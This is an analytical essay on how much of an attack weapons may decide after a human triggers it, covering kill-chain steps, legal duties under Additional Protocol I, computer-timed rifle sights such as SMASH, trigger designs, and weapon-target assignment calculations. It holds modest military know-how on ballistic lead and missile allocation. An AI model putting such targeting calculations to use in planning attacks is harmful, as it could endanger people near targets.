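# What a machine may decide after a human triggers an attack: firing, timing and target selection

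## The steps of an attack and the point at which a human triggers it

Armed forces have left parts of an attack to machines for more than eighty years. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021) begins the American record in May 1943 with Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that steered itself towards German submarines by sound. Heat-seeking missiles reached combat in 1958. Air defence systems with automatic modes followed in the 1980s, and some newer munitions carry software trained beforehand to recognise a type of target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists missiles, radars and warships among the targets that autonomous weapons already attack, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising.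 Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

In each of these attacks, a person sets the rest of the attack in motion by an act such as pulling a trigger, pressing a launch button or giving consent to fire. That act is the trigger, and the person who operates the weapon system and performs it is the operator. Execution is everything that happens after the trigger to make the attack succeed against the target the human chose, such as firing at the right instant, steering and staying on a moving target. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular person, object or group. Governments still disagree about how much of the work before a strike counts as target selection.

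### One missile, one vehicle

An army unit might have a report of an enemy rocket launcher on a country road and a guided missile within range. The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that NATO staff work through an attack on this kind of short-notice target in seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. American officers call much the same sequence a "kill chain". For a single shot, it helps to divide the sequence slightly differently, into detecting, identifying, selecting, authorising, timing the release, guiding, striking and assessing.

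Detecting the launcher means noticing that something is on the road, without yet knowing whether it is a launcher, a lorry or a bus. A soldier can do this with binoculars, and a machine can do it too. The American air defence network SAGE, which dates from the late 1950s, combined reports from scattered radars into tracks of aircraft and showed its operators which defences were within range. The Pentagon's Project Maven now runs image recognition over video and satellite pictures.

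A person identifies an object by looking more closely and checking the image against other reports, while a machine compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics it uses to classify something as a target. A match is much stronger evidence in some cases than in others. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on radars, compares the emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile ones, so the feature it matches is also the one that defines the target class. Software that recognises vehicles from camera images relies on learned visual features, and Sari points out that its reliability then depends on how well those features stand in for the legally relevant ones. For example, a launcher and a lorry may look much alike under a tarpaulin.

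Suppose three launchers are on the road and the unit has one missile. Selecting, in the ordinary sense, requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer one over the others. An officer may pick the lead vehicle because it is closest to a firing position. Software may rank the three and leave the choice to the officer, which is how militaries use decision-support systems. Or the weapon's computer may choose one without human oversight.

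After a vehicle is chosen as a target, the strike still needs approval. In the NATO procedure, the commander who holds engagement authority gives it after the staff have estimated the likely damage to the surroundings and checked the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force. Software can help with the estimate. With a weapon that searches for its own targets, however, people approve a class of objects beforehand, and a positive match then serves as approval for the individual strike in place of a commander's decision.

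The operator can choose the moment of release by watching the launcher and pressing the button once it is clear of a village. Alternatively, the operator can consent to the attack and leave the timing to fire control, the sensing and calculation that aims a weapon and determines when it can hit. According to Work, the functions that the US military has progressively automated include tracking, prioritising, timing when to fire and final homing.

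While the missile is in flight, a person may steer it by video link or hold a laser spot on the vehicle. A "fire-and-forget" missile needs neither, since it homes on the target by itself after launch. Sari does not count this homing as target selection, even where the missile has its own sensors. A weapon directed at one preselected target may refine its point of impact, but it does not choose between candidates. That holds only while the missile keeps homing on the launcher the officer chose.

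Once the strike is under way, a human can usually veto it or do nothing. An operator may be able to send a missile off course if it has a data link, but otherwise has no control after launch. Machines can also break off attacks. The Harpy, for example, aborts its dive if the target radar stops emitting. After the strike, a drone crew or a machine has to check whether the launcher is wrecked. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, assesses its own kills without operator input. This assessment matters because a finding that the target survived may lead straight to another shot, which the original order may not have covered.

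Sari finds automated tools at every stage of military targeting, but no existing system that carries out the whole selection process, from discovering candidates to validating them, on its own. Counting the automated steps would therefore be a poor measure of what the human has given up. It matters more how many steps were complete when the human triggered the attack.

### Three different acts called a trigger

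In the simplest case, the operator sees the launcher on a screen, a sensor is tracking it, a commander has approved the strike, and the operator fires one missile. The steps up to and including authorisation are finished, and only guidance and the strike remain. The launcher is an acquired target, meaning a particular target that someone or something has found and identified, and that is being tracked when the human triggers the attack.

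An operator may instead consent to a planned release. The operator marks the launcher and authorises the shot, and the computer releases the missile some seconds later, when it can hit. The consent applies to the same vehicle and the same track, though it can look weaker than pressing a button because it comes before the firing. This is also a human-triggered attack on an acquired target, provided the consent concerns a target already in view. If the operator consents to fire at whatever launcher next crosses a certain bridge, the operator has approved a description, and a machine must find and identify the target after the trigger.

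Switching on a system that will search for targets goes further in that direction. The operator chooses a class of target, an area and a period, and the system finds and attacks the targets. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a torpedo moored to the sea floor that would release itself when it identified a passing Soviet submarine by its sound, with no further human involvement. An army can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the surroundings partly trigger such a system's use of force, so the person who switched it on will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time. The human deliberately triggers the attack, but no target has been acquired at that point, so the attack falls outside the class that the first two cases belong to.

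Work distinguishes weapons by whether the human chooses the target before activating the weapon or activates the weapon and lets it select the target. Under the January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the first kind is a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is intended to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The second is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by the operator.

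These two categories do not quite match the distinction based on acquired targets, because a specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets, such as one particular tank formation, rather than a single vehicle. When the CBU-105, an American bomb, was used in Iraq in 2003, the aircrew chose a group of armoured vehicles. The bomb released 40 small munitions above the group, and each munition picked out a vehicle. The Pentagon considers this a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the group, even though no person selected the individual vehicles.

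A weapon that has to find its target again alone can count as autonomous even if the crew had a single target in mind when they fired it. A crew fired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s at one enemy ship, on a bearing and an estimated range. If the missile detected nothing at the end of that flight, it began a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached since launch. Work counts the missile as an autonomous weapon, which is reasonable because the ship its radar found might not have been the one the crew fired at.

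### The legal minimum

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". A unit that shoots back at a launcher is therefore legally attacking it, just as a unit that fires first is. The ICRC's online casebook adds that the definition covers land, air and sea warfare that may affect civilians on land. *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, warns against relying only on the definition's brief wording. Article 49 doesn't specify when an attack begins. For a weapon that searches for targets, the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, while the United States has argued that activation alone might not be an attack.

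Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Its central duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The British military manual extends this responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack proceeds. In the launcher case, the duties clearly apply to the commander who approves the strike and may also apply to the operator.

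These people must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the law does not protect it. Sari breaks the duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to come under fire is the one the information concerns. The last part is easy to overlook. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but the attacker must still confirm that the shape on the road is a launcher. The duty requires effort rather than a correct result, so an honest mistake after proper checks need not breach it. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France requires reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Sari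 also treats verification as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

They must also weigh the harm to civilians. The protocol forbids an attack if the expected loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This judgement has to be made for a particular target in a particular place, not for launchers in general, because attacking the same vehicle may be lawful on an empty road and unlawful ten minutes later beside a crowded market.

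Finally, Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it enjoys special protection, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate. A closer picture may show that the target is a lorry after all. The crew may also climb out with their hands up, and Article 41 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* forbids attacking people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states infer from the duty to cancel that weapons must be designed so that a person can intervene throughout the attack. Other states reply that this requirement could make fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, because nobody can recall them after launch.

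When the target has already been acquired, a human can verify the vehicle that the missile will hit and weigh the harm before triggering the attack. The duty that chiefly applies afterwards is the duty to cancel the attack. If the human instead activates a weapon that searches for targets, part of the verification has to wait until the machine has found something. This difference depends on the target staying the same between the trigger and the strike, which is when a machine may time the shot, set the order of several shots or steer the missile. Which steps can a machine take after the trigger without changing who or what is attacked?

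## Letting the computer choose the moment of the shot

Timing is the smallest decision a person can hand over to a machine after triggering an attack. The person has already chosen a target that is in view, and the computer decides only when the weapon fires. Armies now issue rifle sights that work this way. The most widely reported is SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, which troops use mainly against small drones.

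### From the lock to the shot

SMASH replaces the ordinary sight on a rifle. Its computer searches the camera picture for possible targets and draws a box around what it finds, as Wasserbly (2023) explained in the defence magazine *Janes*. In the British version, movement such as the turning of a quadcopter's rotors prompts the box, according to Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones*. Scott Thompson, Smart Shooter's American manager, says users identify the target either independently or with guidance from the detection system (Schogol, 2026, *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*).

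The shooter next locks the sight onto the target by putting the crosshairs on it, holding down a button on the rifle's handguard, and then releasing the button. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) describes Devin Schweiss demonstrating this for the company in Las Vegas. According to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*, the sight stays locked onto a drone even if the drone or the soldier moves.

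The computer then works out where the drone will be when a bullet arrives and shows the shooter where to aim. According to the news site DroneXL (2026), it takes account of range, speed, wind and humidity. The shooter pulls and holds the trigger, but the rifle does not fire yet. The shooter steers the crosshairs towards the aim point, and the rifle fires when the two line up well enough. The technical name for this is "ballistically calculated coincident shot release" (Savage, *British Army to receive new C-UAS capability*).

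American troops learn the technique at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, where an instructor told Lange (2025, *Drone busting*) that the wait can last from a few seconds to two minutes. DroneXL puts the sight's effective range against drones at about 250 metres (820 feet). A drone flying straight at 20 metres per second would cross a circle of that radius in at most 25 seconds, so the longest waits presumably involve drones that hover or circle, or students who struggle to line up the crosshairs.

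Schweiss said that the system fires the rifle, but in Lange's account the computer sends a command to the pistol grip, which then lets the shooter finish pulling the trigger. Forces News likewise describes a sight that blocks the trigger and later unlocks it. If Lange and Forces News are right, the shooter's finger still supplies the force. This hardly affects the timing, because a finger that is already squeezing will fire the rifle as soon as the trigger unlocks, but it does affect whether the shooter can still call off the shot.

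DroneXL also writes that the rifle "physically cannot fire" until the computer rates a hit as more than 95 per cent probable. That limit applies to the assisted mode. Schweiss told Cox that the shooter can fire without the lock at any time, for instance when a target is close and the shot must be quick.

### Why people mistime the shot

Suppose a drone crosses 200 metres in front of a soldier at 20 metres per second, and a bullet fired at it averages 800 metres per second over that distance.

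Flight time = 200 m ÷ 800 m/s = 0.25 s

Lead = 20 m/s × 0.25 s = 5 m

The soldier has to aim 5 metres in front of the drone, which is about seventeen times the width of a 0.3-metre drone. Misjudging its speed by just 0.6 metres per second, or 3 per cent, shifts the bullet by 0.15 metres, from the drone's centre to its edge. Gravity also pulls the bullet down by about 0.3 metres during the flight. A practised shooter can learn rough rules for all this, but a computer that measures range and speed can calculate where to aim for each target.

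A soldier who knows where to aim must still fire at the right moment, because nobody can hold a rifle perfectly still while following a moving object. If the aim point drifts across the correct spot at 1 metre per second, measured at the drone's distance, it stays on a target 0.3 metres wide for 0.3 seconds. People typically take 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to react to something they see, and then have to finish pulling the trigger. A soldier who waits to see the sights line up therefore has less than a tenth of a second to spare. If the aim point crosses a round target 0.1 metres from its centre, the window shrinks to 0.22 seconds and the soldier will probably fire too late.

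Good marksmen compensate for their reaction time by starting to squeeze the trigger before the sights line up, so they must predict their own wobble as well as the target's movement. The computer can measure both and release the shot in a small fraction of human reaction time. heise online's *Smash 2000L* describes the benefit as the removal of human timing errors.

However, the computer cannot correct the shot during the quarter of a second that the bullet takes to reach the drone. If the drone accelerates at 5 metres per second squared just as the rifle fires, it will be 0.16 metres from the predicted spot when the bullet arrives, slightly more than half the drone's width. A perfectly timed shot can therefore miss, and any probability the computer calculates depends on the drone continuing roughly as before.

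### Hit rates and orders

We Are The Mighty, an American military news site, cites Smart Shooter's own figure of a 95 per cent hit rate. DroneXL gives 95 per cent as the predicted chance of a hit that the computer must reach before it permits a shot. This threshold would match the actual hit rate only if the computer's predictions were accurate.

The most detailed trial result comes from the Dutch army, which tested the sight for two days in the Austrian mountains. sUAS News' *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter’s SMASH solution in the Austrian high mountains* (2021) reported that soldiers hit all 67 target drones, at up to 200 metres and in fog and blowing snow, with no more than three shots at each. Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* shows that this figure also comes from the maker. The Dutch forces reported only that the sight significantly increased the chance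 of a hit.

Even if the Dutch result is accurate, it does not support a hit rate of 95 per cent per shot. If each shot had an independent 80 per cent chance of hitting, three misses in a row would happen less than once in a hundred attempts, so soldiers would hit all 67 drones more than half the time.

The best available estimate from a user is also 80 per cent. Squadron Leader Hugo Morris, a counter-drone specialist in the Royal Air Force Regiment, told Forces News that a trained user has up to an 80 per cent chance of hitting with the first round, compared with zero with a conventional sight. This is one officer's statement rather than a published trial, and "up to" makes 80 per cent a maximum. According to We Are The Mighty, the Israeli military has said that SMASH quadrupled its soldiers' chances of a hit, but that could mean a rise from 20 to 80 per cent or from 5 to 20. The sight very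 probably makes a large difference against drones, but the size of that difference is uncertain, and the 95 per cent figure comes only from the company.

Armed forces have still bought the sights in growing numbers. A photograph in Task & Purpose's *The Army is officially adopting a ‘guaranteed hit’ smart scope* shows coalition troops adjusting them near At-Tanf in Syria in May 2020. In June 2023 Britain announced a £4.6 million contract for its army, with an initial 225 sights, and its three services now use about 500. The company said in October 2023 that its American sales of one model were "in the hundreds". The US Marine Corps told Military Times (2025) that it would start fielding the sights in the fiscal year beginning that October. *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles* (Schogol, 2026) reported in April 2026 that marines bound for the region were training with them.

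The US Army followed in May 2026 with a $10.7 million order. On 29 September 2026, Smart Shooter announced a three-year framework contract worth up to $150 million with a Pentagon counter-drone task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* reported that thousands of the sights were already deployed. The latest customer, a European NATO member that the company did not name, signed a $1.1 million contract in November for delivery in spring 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*.

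### Ships, tanks and a hunting rifle

Naval gunners dealt with a similar timing problem long before rifles carried computers. A ship that rolls five degrees to each side every ten seconds passes through the upright position at about three degrees per second. Firing a tenth of a second late leaves the barrel about a third of a degree too high or too low, enough to spoil a long-range shot. Between the world wars, navies timed the shot with a gyroscope, which keeps its orientation while the ship rolls around it. The firing circuit had two switches in series. The gunner closed one by holding down a firing key, and the gyroscope closed the other when the deck reached the chosen angle.

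Many modern tanks apply the same principle over rough ground. The gunner's sight is light and easy to keep steady, but the heavy gun lags behind it. When the gunner presses the firing button, the gun fires only once it is within a small angle of the direction the computer has calculated. The delay is usually too short for the gunner to notice.

Ships' guns also have a firing cut-out, a switch that breaks the circuit whenever the barrel points at part of the ship itself, even if the gun is well aimed at the enemy. The cut-out protects the ship, unlike the gyroscope's switch, which helps the gunner hit the target.

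The Texan company TrackingPoint made computer-timed fire available to civilians in 2013. Alton (2020), in *New Computer Technology Makes Anyone a Good Marksman with Little Training*, traces this kind of rifle to the ballistic computers that tanks had carried for decades, which eventually became small enough to mount on a rifle. According to IDGA's *The Smart Rifle That Decides When to Shoot (and Never Misses)*, TrackingPoint's rifle cost at least $22,000 and could hit targets 1,000 yards away. The shooter marked the target by pressing a small button near the trigger, then pulled the trigger, but the rifle fired only when it pointed in exactly the right direction.

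The sequence is almost the same as with SMASH, but the difficulty here is distance. At 1,000 yards, an object 0.3 metres wide spans about a fiftieth of a degree, so trembling hands or a jerk of the trigger finger can cause a miss even on a stationary target. The company built the rifle largely for hunters and target shooters, who had time to choose and mark a target. SMASH is used mainly against fast targets at much shorter range, and its software also helps to find them.

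### Letting go of the trigger

These weapons all separate the trigger pull from the shot. They can do this in two ways, and which one a weapon uses matters more than how long the delay lasts.

With a held trigger, the weapon fires only if the human is holding the trigger when the computer determines that the aim is good. With a committed trigger, a single press is enough, and the weapon fires at the next good alignment even if the human has let go. The old naval firing key was a held trigger. SMASH appears to have one too. Schweiss described holding the trigger down until the shot, and Lange reports that the shooter has to finish the pull, in which case the weapon cannot fire after the shooter lets go. IDGA writes that once the shooter has pulled the TrackingPoint rifle's trigger, "it's up to the gun to decide when to shoot", which would fit either design.

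Suppose a soldier locks onto a drone and pulls the trigger. Four seconds later a friendly helicopter appears behind the drone, and two seconds after that the rifle is correctly aimed at the drone. With a held trigger, the soldier has two seconds to notice the helicopter and let go, which is plenty. With a committed trigger, letting go does not cancel the shot, so the rifle will fire unless the soldier swings the barrel away. If the weapon is on a motorized mount that follows the locked target, the operator cannot swing it away and needs a separate control to abort. Smart Shooter already sells remote-controlled and vehicle-mounted versions of its system as well as handheld ones, so the design of the trigger will become increasingly important.

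Holding the trigger does not help if the helicopter appears a tenth of a second before the shot, because the soldier cannot react in time. The soldier is also looking through a sight and concentrating on lining up two marks, which makes it hard to notice anything else. After a minute, the fact that the soldier is still squeezing the trigger may show little more than that they have not reconsidered.

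With a held trigger, therefore, the computer picks the instant of the shot, but the human can still decide not to fire until roughly the last quarter of a second. This gives a soldier a practical way to obey the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57. With a committed trigger, the human makes only the original decision and has to judge beforehand that the shot will be acceptable at every moment when it might come, which gets harder as the wait gets longer. The Jerusalem Post writes that operators of SMASH keep "full decision authority" over an engagement. Provided that letting go of the trigger works, this is a fair description of their control over whether to shoot and at what, but not over when, because the computer chooses the moment.

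### A hostage in the line of fire

If timing the shot only carries out the human's decision, then the moment of firing should not affect anything the human decided. The drone over an empty field meets this condition. Smart Shooter's advertising describes a much harder case, in which a gunman hides behind a hostage. The marksman selects the gunman in the sight and pulls the trigger, and the computer then makes what Smart Shooter calls the "split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire".

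One can reasonably argue that the computer is still executing the marksman's decision. The marksman has chosen the gunman as the target, decided to shoot and accepted some risk to the hostage. The computer cannot select the hostage as a target, and by reducing misses it may well make the hostage safer than an unaided shot would.

The best moment for hitting the gunman may not be the safest for the hostage. Smart Shooter mentions no check for the hostage, and Cox, Lange and Wasserbly all describe only one condition for firing, that the shot should hit the locked target. Suppose a shot has a 96 per cent chance of hitting the gunman and a 3 per cent chance of hitting the hostage. Half a second later the hostage leans away, and the chances are 90 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A computer that requires a 95 per cent chance of hitting the gunman would fire at the first moment but not at the second,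 whereas many marksmen would wait for the second.

A 95 per cent threshold is also more dangerous here than in open sky, because up to one shot in twenty may miss. Most bullets that miss a drone hit nothing else nearby, but if the hostage fills half of the space around the visible part of the gunman, about one shot in forty would hit the hostage. A bullet that hits the gunman may also pass through and hit the hostage. If the gunman drags the hostage across the line of fire, the sight might lose its lock and withhold the shot, but that would not mean it had detected a person in the way.

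When a bystander is near the target, an unaided marksman waits for a gap and picks the instant with both people in mind. With the sight, the marksman authorizes the shot without choosing its exact moment, and the computer picks the instant by tracking only the target. The computer is just carrying out the marksman's decision only if the danger to everyone else is about the same at every moment the weapon might fire. If that danger changes, the choice of moment is partly a choice about who may get hurt.

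The same issue can arise with drones. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* placed a 2026 counter-drone purchase under Domestic Shield, a programme that includes defending bases in the United States. Some bases are next to towns, and a rifle bullet that misses a drone can travel a few kilometres. As the soldier follows the drone, the barrel may point over open fields at one moment and over houses the next, and a calculation based only on the drone does not account for the difference.

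A held trigger helps if the marksman can watch the hostage, or the houses, and let go in time. Otherwise the computer needs a second condition, like the cut-out that stops a ship's gun from firing at the ship itself. Engineers can set the gun's forbidden directions once because the ship's structure stays in one place. Because hostages move, the computer would have to recognise them, track them and forecast where they will be when the bullet arrives. Someone would also have to decide in advance how much risk to the hostage is acceptable, perhaps 1 per cent, perhaps none that the computer can detect. That limit would protect the hostage, but it would replace a judgement the marksman used to make on the spot.

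### Rifles that refuse to fire

After a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the lawyer Zaid Al-Ali proposed extending this kind of protection to all firearms (*Should Guns Be Able to Say No?*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). These "limited-target firearms" would use AI to recognise blatantly unlawful targets, such as children, and lock the trigger. Governments would first encourage the technology through research funding, procurement and liability rules. If it proved reliable, they could then require it in all new civilian and military firearms.

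In reply to worries about human agency, Al-Ali mainly argues that the law already accepts machines that overrule people. Cars brake by themselves when a driver fails to respond to an imminent crash, and the fittings on hospital gas cylinders prevent staff from connecting the wrong gas. If a soldier panicked and tried to shoot at a shadow, a rifle that detected a child would lock its trigger, and the soldier would be unlikely to draw another weapon and shoot anyway. Al-Ali attributes a large share of civilian casualties to accident and negligence, but gives no figure. Al-Ali concedes that the software would sometimes misjudge people because of their height, posture or the light, but argues that it should be judged by whether it reduces harm overall.

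The comparison with brakes is strongest for a school shooting, where it is almost always better if the rifle does not fire. In war, a soldier may be facing someone who is about to shoot, and may die if the software mistakes a short attacker for a child and blocks the shot. It is also harder in war to tell whether a shot is lawful than the example of a child suggests, because a civilian and a fighter out of uniform can look the same.

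Even a sight that withholds fire only to improve accuracy affects how much force a soldier can use. Suppose a drone is diving at a trench and the soldier has time for three hurried shots, each with a 40 per cent chance of hitting. Together they have a 78 per cent chance of stopping it. If the soldier must instead wait for a single shot with a 95 per cent chance of hitting, and the chance of getting one in time is only 70 per cent, the chance of stopping the drone falls to about 67 per cent. The accuracy threshold saves ammunition, which heise online takes to be its purpose, but in this case it would leave the soldier less safe. This is why it matters that the soldier can fire without the lock, as Schweiss described.

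A computer that can withhold fire makes a decision about force, because it determines whether a shot is fired. This is still a weaker power than choosing a target, since a rifle that can only withhold fire cannot start an attack. Al-Ali stresses that such a rifle takes away some of the user's agency without replacing it with the machine's.

That holds only if the human has already chosen one target. If a soldier holds the trigger down and swings a rifle across five people in a doorway, while software blocks every shot except at someone it classifies as armed, the software determines which of the five the soldier shoots, even though it only withholds fire. SMASH avoids this because the shooter locks one object before the wait begins, and the assisted shot can only go to that object. If the shooter could lock several objects at once, the computer would determine which one to shoot first by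 picking the moment to fire.

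## Letting the computer order and share out the shots

After an operator approves several targets at once, it must still be decided which target to hit first, how far apart to space the shots, and which weapon to use on each target. In January 2026 the drone software company Auterion tested a system that leaves these decisions to a computer. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that one operator used three small drones to strike three separate targets at the same time on a range in Florida. According to the technology site iHLS, the operator selected the targets on a screen, and the software then assigned the tasks, set the priorities and managed the timing.

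The operator had approved all three targets and there was a drone for each, so the software could change how the drones carried out the attack but not which targets they attacked. When there are fewer weapons than targets, or when some weapons miss, the software can also change which targets they attack.

### Order, spacing and repeat shots

The order of the shots matters because the first explosion warns everyone nearby. If a missile destroys one of three rocket launchers, the other two crews will fire or drive away. A computer may therefore start with the launcher that seems readiest to fire, or make all the weapons arrive together. For example, if two drones fly at 50 metres per second to targets 6 and 4 kilometres away, the flights take 120 and 80 seconds, so the second drone has to leave 40 seconds after the first for both to arrive at the same time.

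Sharing out the shots is harder when the weapons must first find the target. CIMSEC (2024), a maritime security centre, describes a salvo of missiles that spreads out to search. When one missile detects the target, it sends the target's location to the others and they converge, but those near the end of their range may be unable to join the attack.

A computer can also fire again after a miss. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) distinguishes between firing several weapons at a target together and firing them one after another until one hits. With two missiles that each have a 0.7 chance of a kill, the combined chance is the same either way:

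Chance of a kill = 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

Firing both together always uses two missiles. Firing the second only if the first misses uses 1.3 on average, because the first misses 30 per cent of the time. Planners call this "shoot-look-shoot". It saves ammunition but takes longer, and a person or machine has to judge correctly whether the first missile worked. The 0.91 figure assumes the misses are independent, which is optimistic if the smoke that hid the target from the first missile is still there for the second.

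### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers have a standard way to calculate which weapon should go to which target. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state the basic problem as minimising the value of the targets that can be expected to survive:

Minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i stands for a weapon and j for a target. Vⱼ is the value of target j, meaning how much the attacker wants to destroy it. The chance that weapon i destroys target j is pᵢⱼ, so the chance that the target survives that weapon is 1 − pᵢⱼ. The computer controls only xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so weapons sent elsewhere don't affect target j's chance of survival. Πᵢ multiplies the survival chances for all the weapons, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all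 the targets. Each weapon must go to exactly one target.

Suppose an operator has approved attacks on a rocket launcher worth 10 and a military supply lorry worth 2, and has two missiles, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying either vehicle. The expected surviving value is:

- Both missiles at the launcher: 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 2 = 2.9
- One missile at each vehicle: 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.6
- Both missiles at the lorry: 10 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 10.18

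The computer therefore sends both missiles at the launcher and none at the lorry. It has stayed within the operator's list, but it has also decided to attack the launcher's crew rather than the lorry's driver.

Modest changes to the inputs reverse this result. If the lorry were worth 4, firing one missile at each vehicle would leave 4.2 and firing both at the launcher would leave 4.9, so the computer would attack both vehicles. It would also attack both vehicles if each missile had a 0.85 chance of a kill. An engineer who revises a missile's estimated performance can therefore bring the driver under attack without anyone reconsidering the lorry.

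The firing method matters as much as the values. If the computer fires one missile at the launcher and then looks, it can send the second at the lorry after a kill, or at the launcher again after a miss:

Expected surviving value = 0.7 × (2 × 0.3) + 0.3 × (10 × 0.3 + 2) = 1.92

This is better for the attacker than 2.9. But the driver, who is never attacked under the simultaneous plan, is now attacked seven times in ten. The operator approved the same two vehicles in both cases.

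Armies have good reason to hand over this calculation, because no officer could compare so many alternatives. Ten weapons and ten targets allow ten billion assignments, and Pytlak and colleagues report that recent methods can solve problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets. The officer influences the result through the list, the values and any limits on the plan. Even the values may come from software, since air defence systems often use algorithms to estimate what an approaching object is and the intent behind its approach. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a language model to reassign interceptors during an engagement, which would make the reasons for a change harder to inspect than a table of values.

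*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which assigns targets and determines when and what to strike can "select and engage" in the sense of the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. That is convincing for software that also finds the targets. It is less convincing for a closed list, even if the computer spares the lorry, because the operator has already verified both vehicles and accepted an attack on either. Work's list of automated functions and a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress both use the phrase "prioritizing selected targets", so in both the ranking applies to targets already selected.

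The operator needs to know whether approving the list means "attack both vehicles" or "attack whichever of them you can", because the basic formula implements only the second. One of the reformulations that Pytlak and colleagues discuss assumes that every target receives at least one weapon, which here would force the computer to fire one missile at each vehicle.

The formula also has no term for harm to bystanders. Two missiles fired at a launcher beside a farmhouse may endanger the family inside much more than one would. If the operator weighed the harm from a single missile, the computer should not be free to send two. Sharing out weapons within a closed list is execution when the operator has approved each target and would accept every allocation the computer is allowed to make.

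### Reserve targets, second shots and new arrivals

If the first missile in a salvo destroys the launcher while the second is still in flight, the second can crash somewhere empty, destroy itself or go to a reserve target. The basic formula always picks a target, because it requires every weapon to have one. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which describes how networked weapons can solve the assignment problem among themselves, also counts the cost of using each weapon. A missile sent at the lorry reduces the expected surviving value by 1.4, so firing it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. Once the missile is in the air, however, its cost can't be recovered, so the same calculation ranks almost any reserve target above self-destruction.

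Diverting the missile to the lorry is still execution if the operator named that lorry as the reserve target, checked it and weighed the harm that hitting it could cause nearby, and a sensor has tracked it since. The lorry's surroundings must also still be similar to those the operator considered. If the reserve is "any other military vehicle nearby", the machine has to find and identify a target after the trigger, so the diversion is target selection.

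A second shot at a damaged vehicle is harder to classify. Suppose the operator orders the machine to keep firing until the launcher is a wreck. The first missile cripples it, and the crew starts to climb out. Another missile would hit the same vehicle, so the machine would not be choosing a new target. But the launcher may no longer be able to fire, which would reduce the military advantage of hitting it again. Crew members who run for cover with their weapons generally remain lawful targets, while Article 41 protects those who surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. A sensor that checks only whether the launcher still works would not detect whether the crew is fleeing, surrendering or wounded.

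If the missiles arrive half a second apart, nobody can learn anything in between, and both belong to the attack that the operator approved. If 40 seconds pass, a human could see the crew and cancel the second shot. Firing it without checking still executes the original order in a narrow sense, but the order now relies on outdated information, so the second shot should need a new human decision. The quick volley is easier to defend as execution of the order, even though it gives the crew no chance to surrender.

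The clearest departure from execution comes when something new enters the group. Suppose both missiles are still available and a third vehicle joins the launcher and the lorry. The software classifies it as a command vehicle worth 12, adds it to the list and recalculates. The best plan now sends one missile at the command vehicle and one at the launcher:

Expected surviving value = 12 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 = 8.6

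The software has moved one missile from a target the operator approved to a vehicle no human has examined, which might be an ambulance that has come for the wounded. Attacking that vehicle is target selection, even though the software used the same formula as before.

This is less obvious when a human approves a group rather than a list, because the approval then covers every vehicle in the group, as it did with the CBU-105. That is reasonable for vehicles that were there when the human approved the attack. But if the approval also covered later arrivals, a vehicle could become a target by driving up. Software can avoid this by adding vehicles to the target list only with a human's approval, though it can remove destroyed targets on its own.

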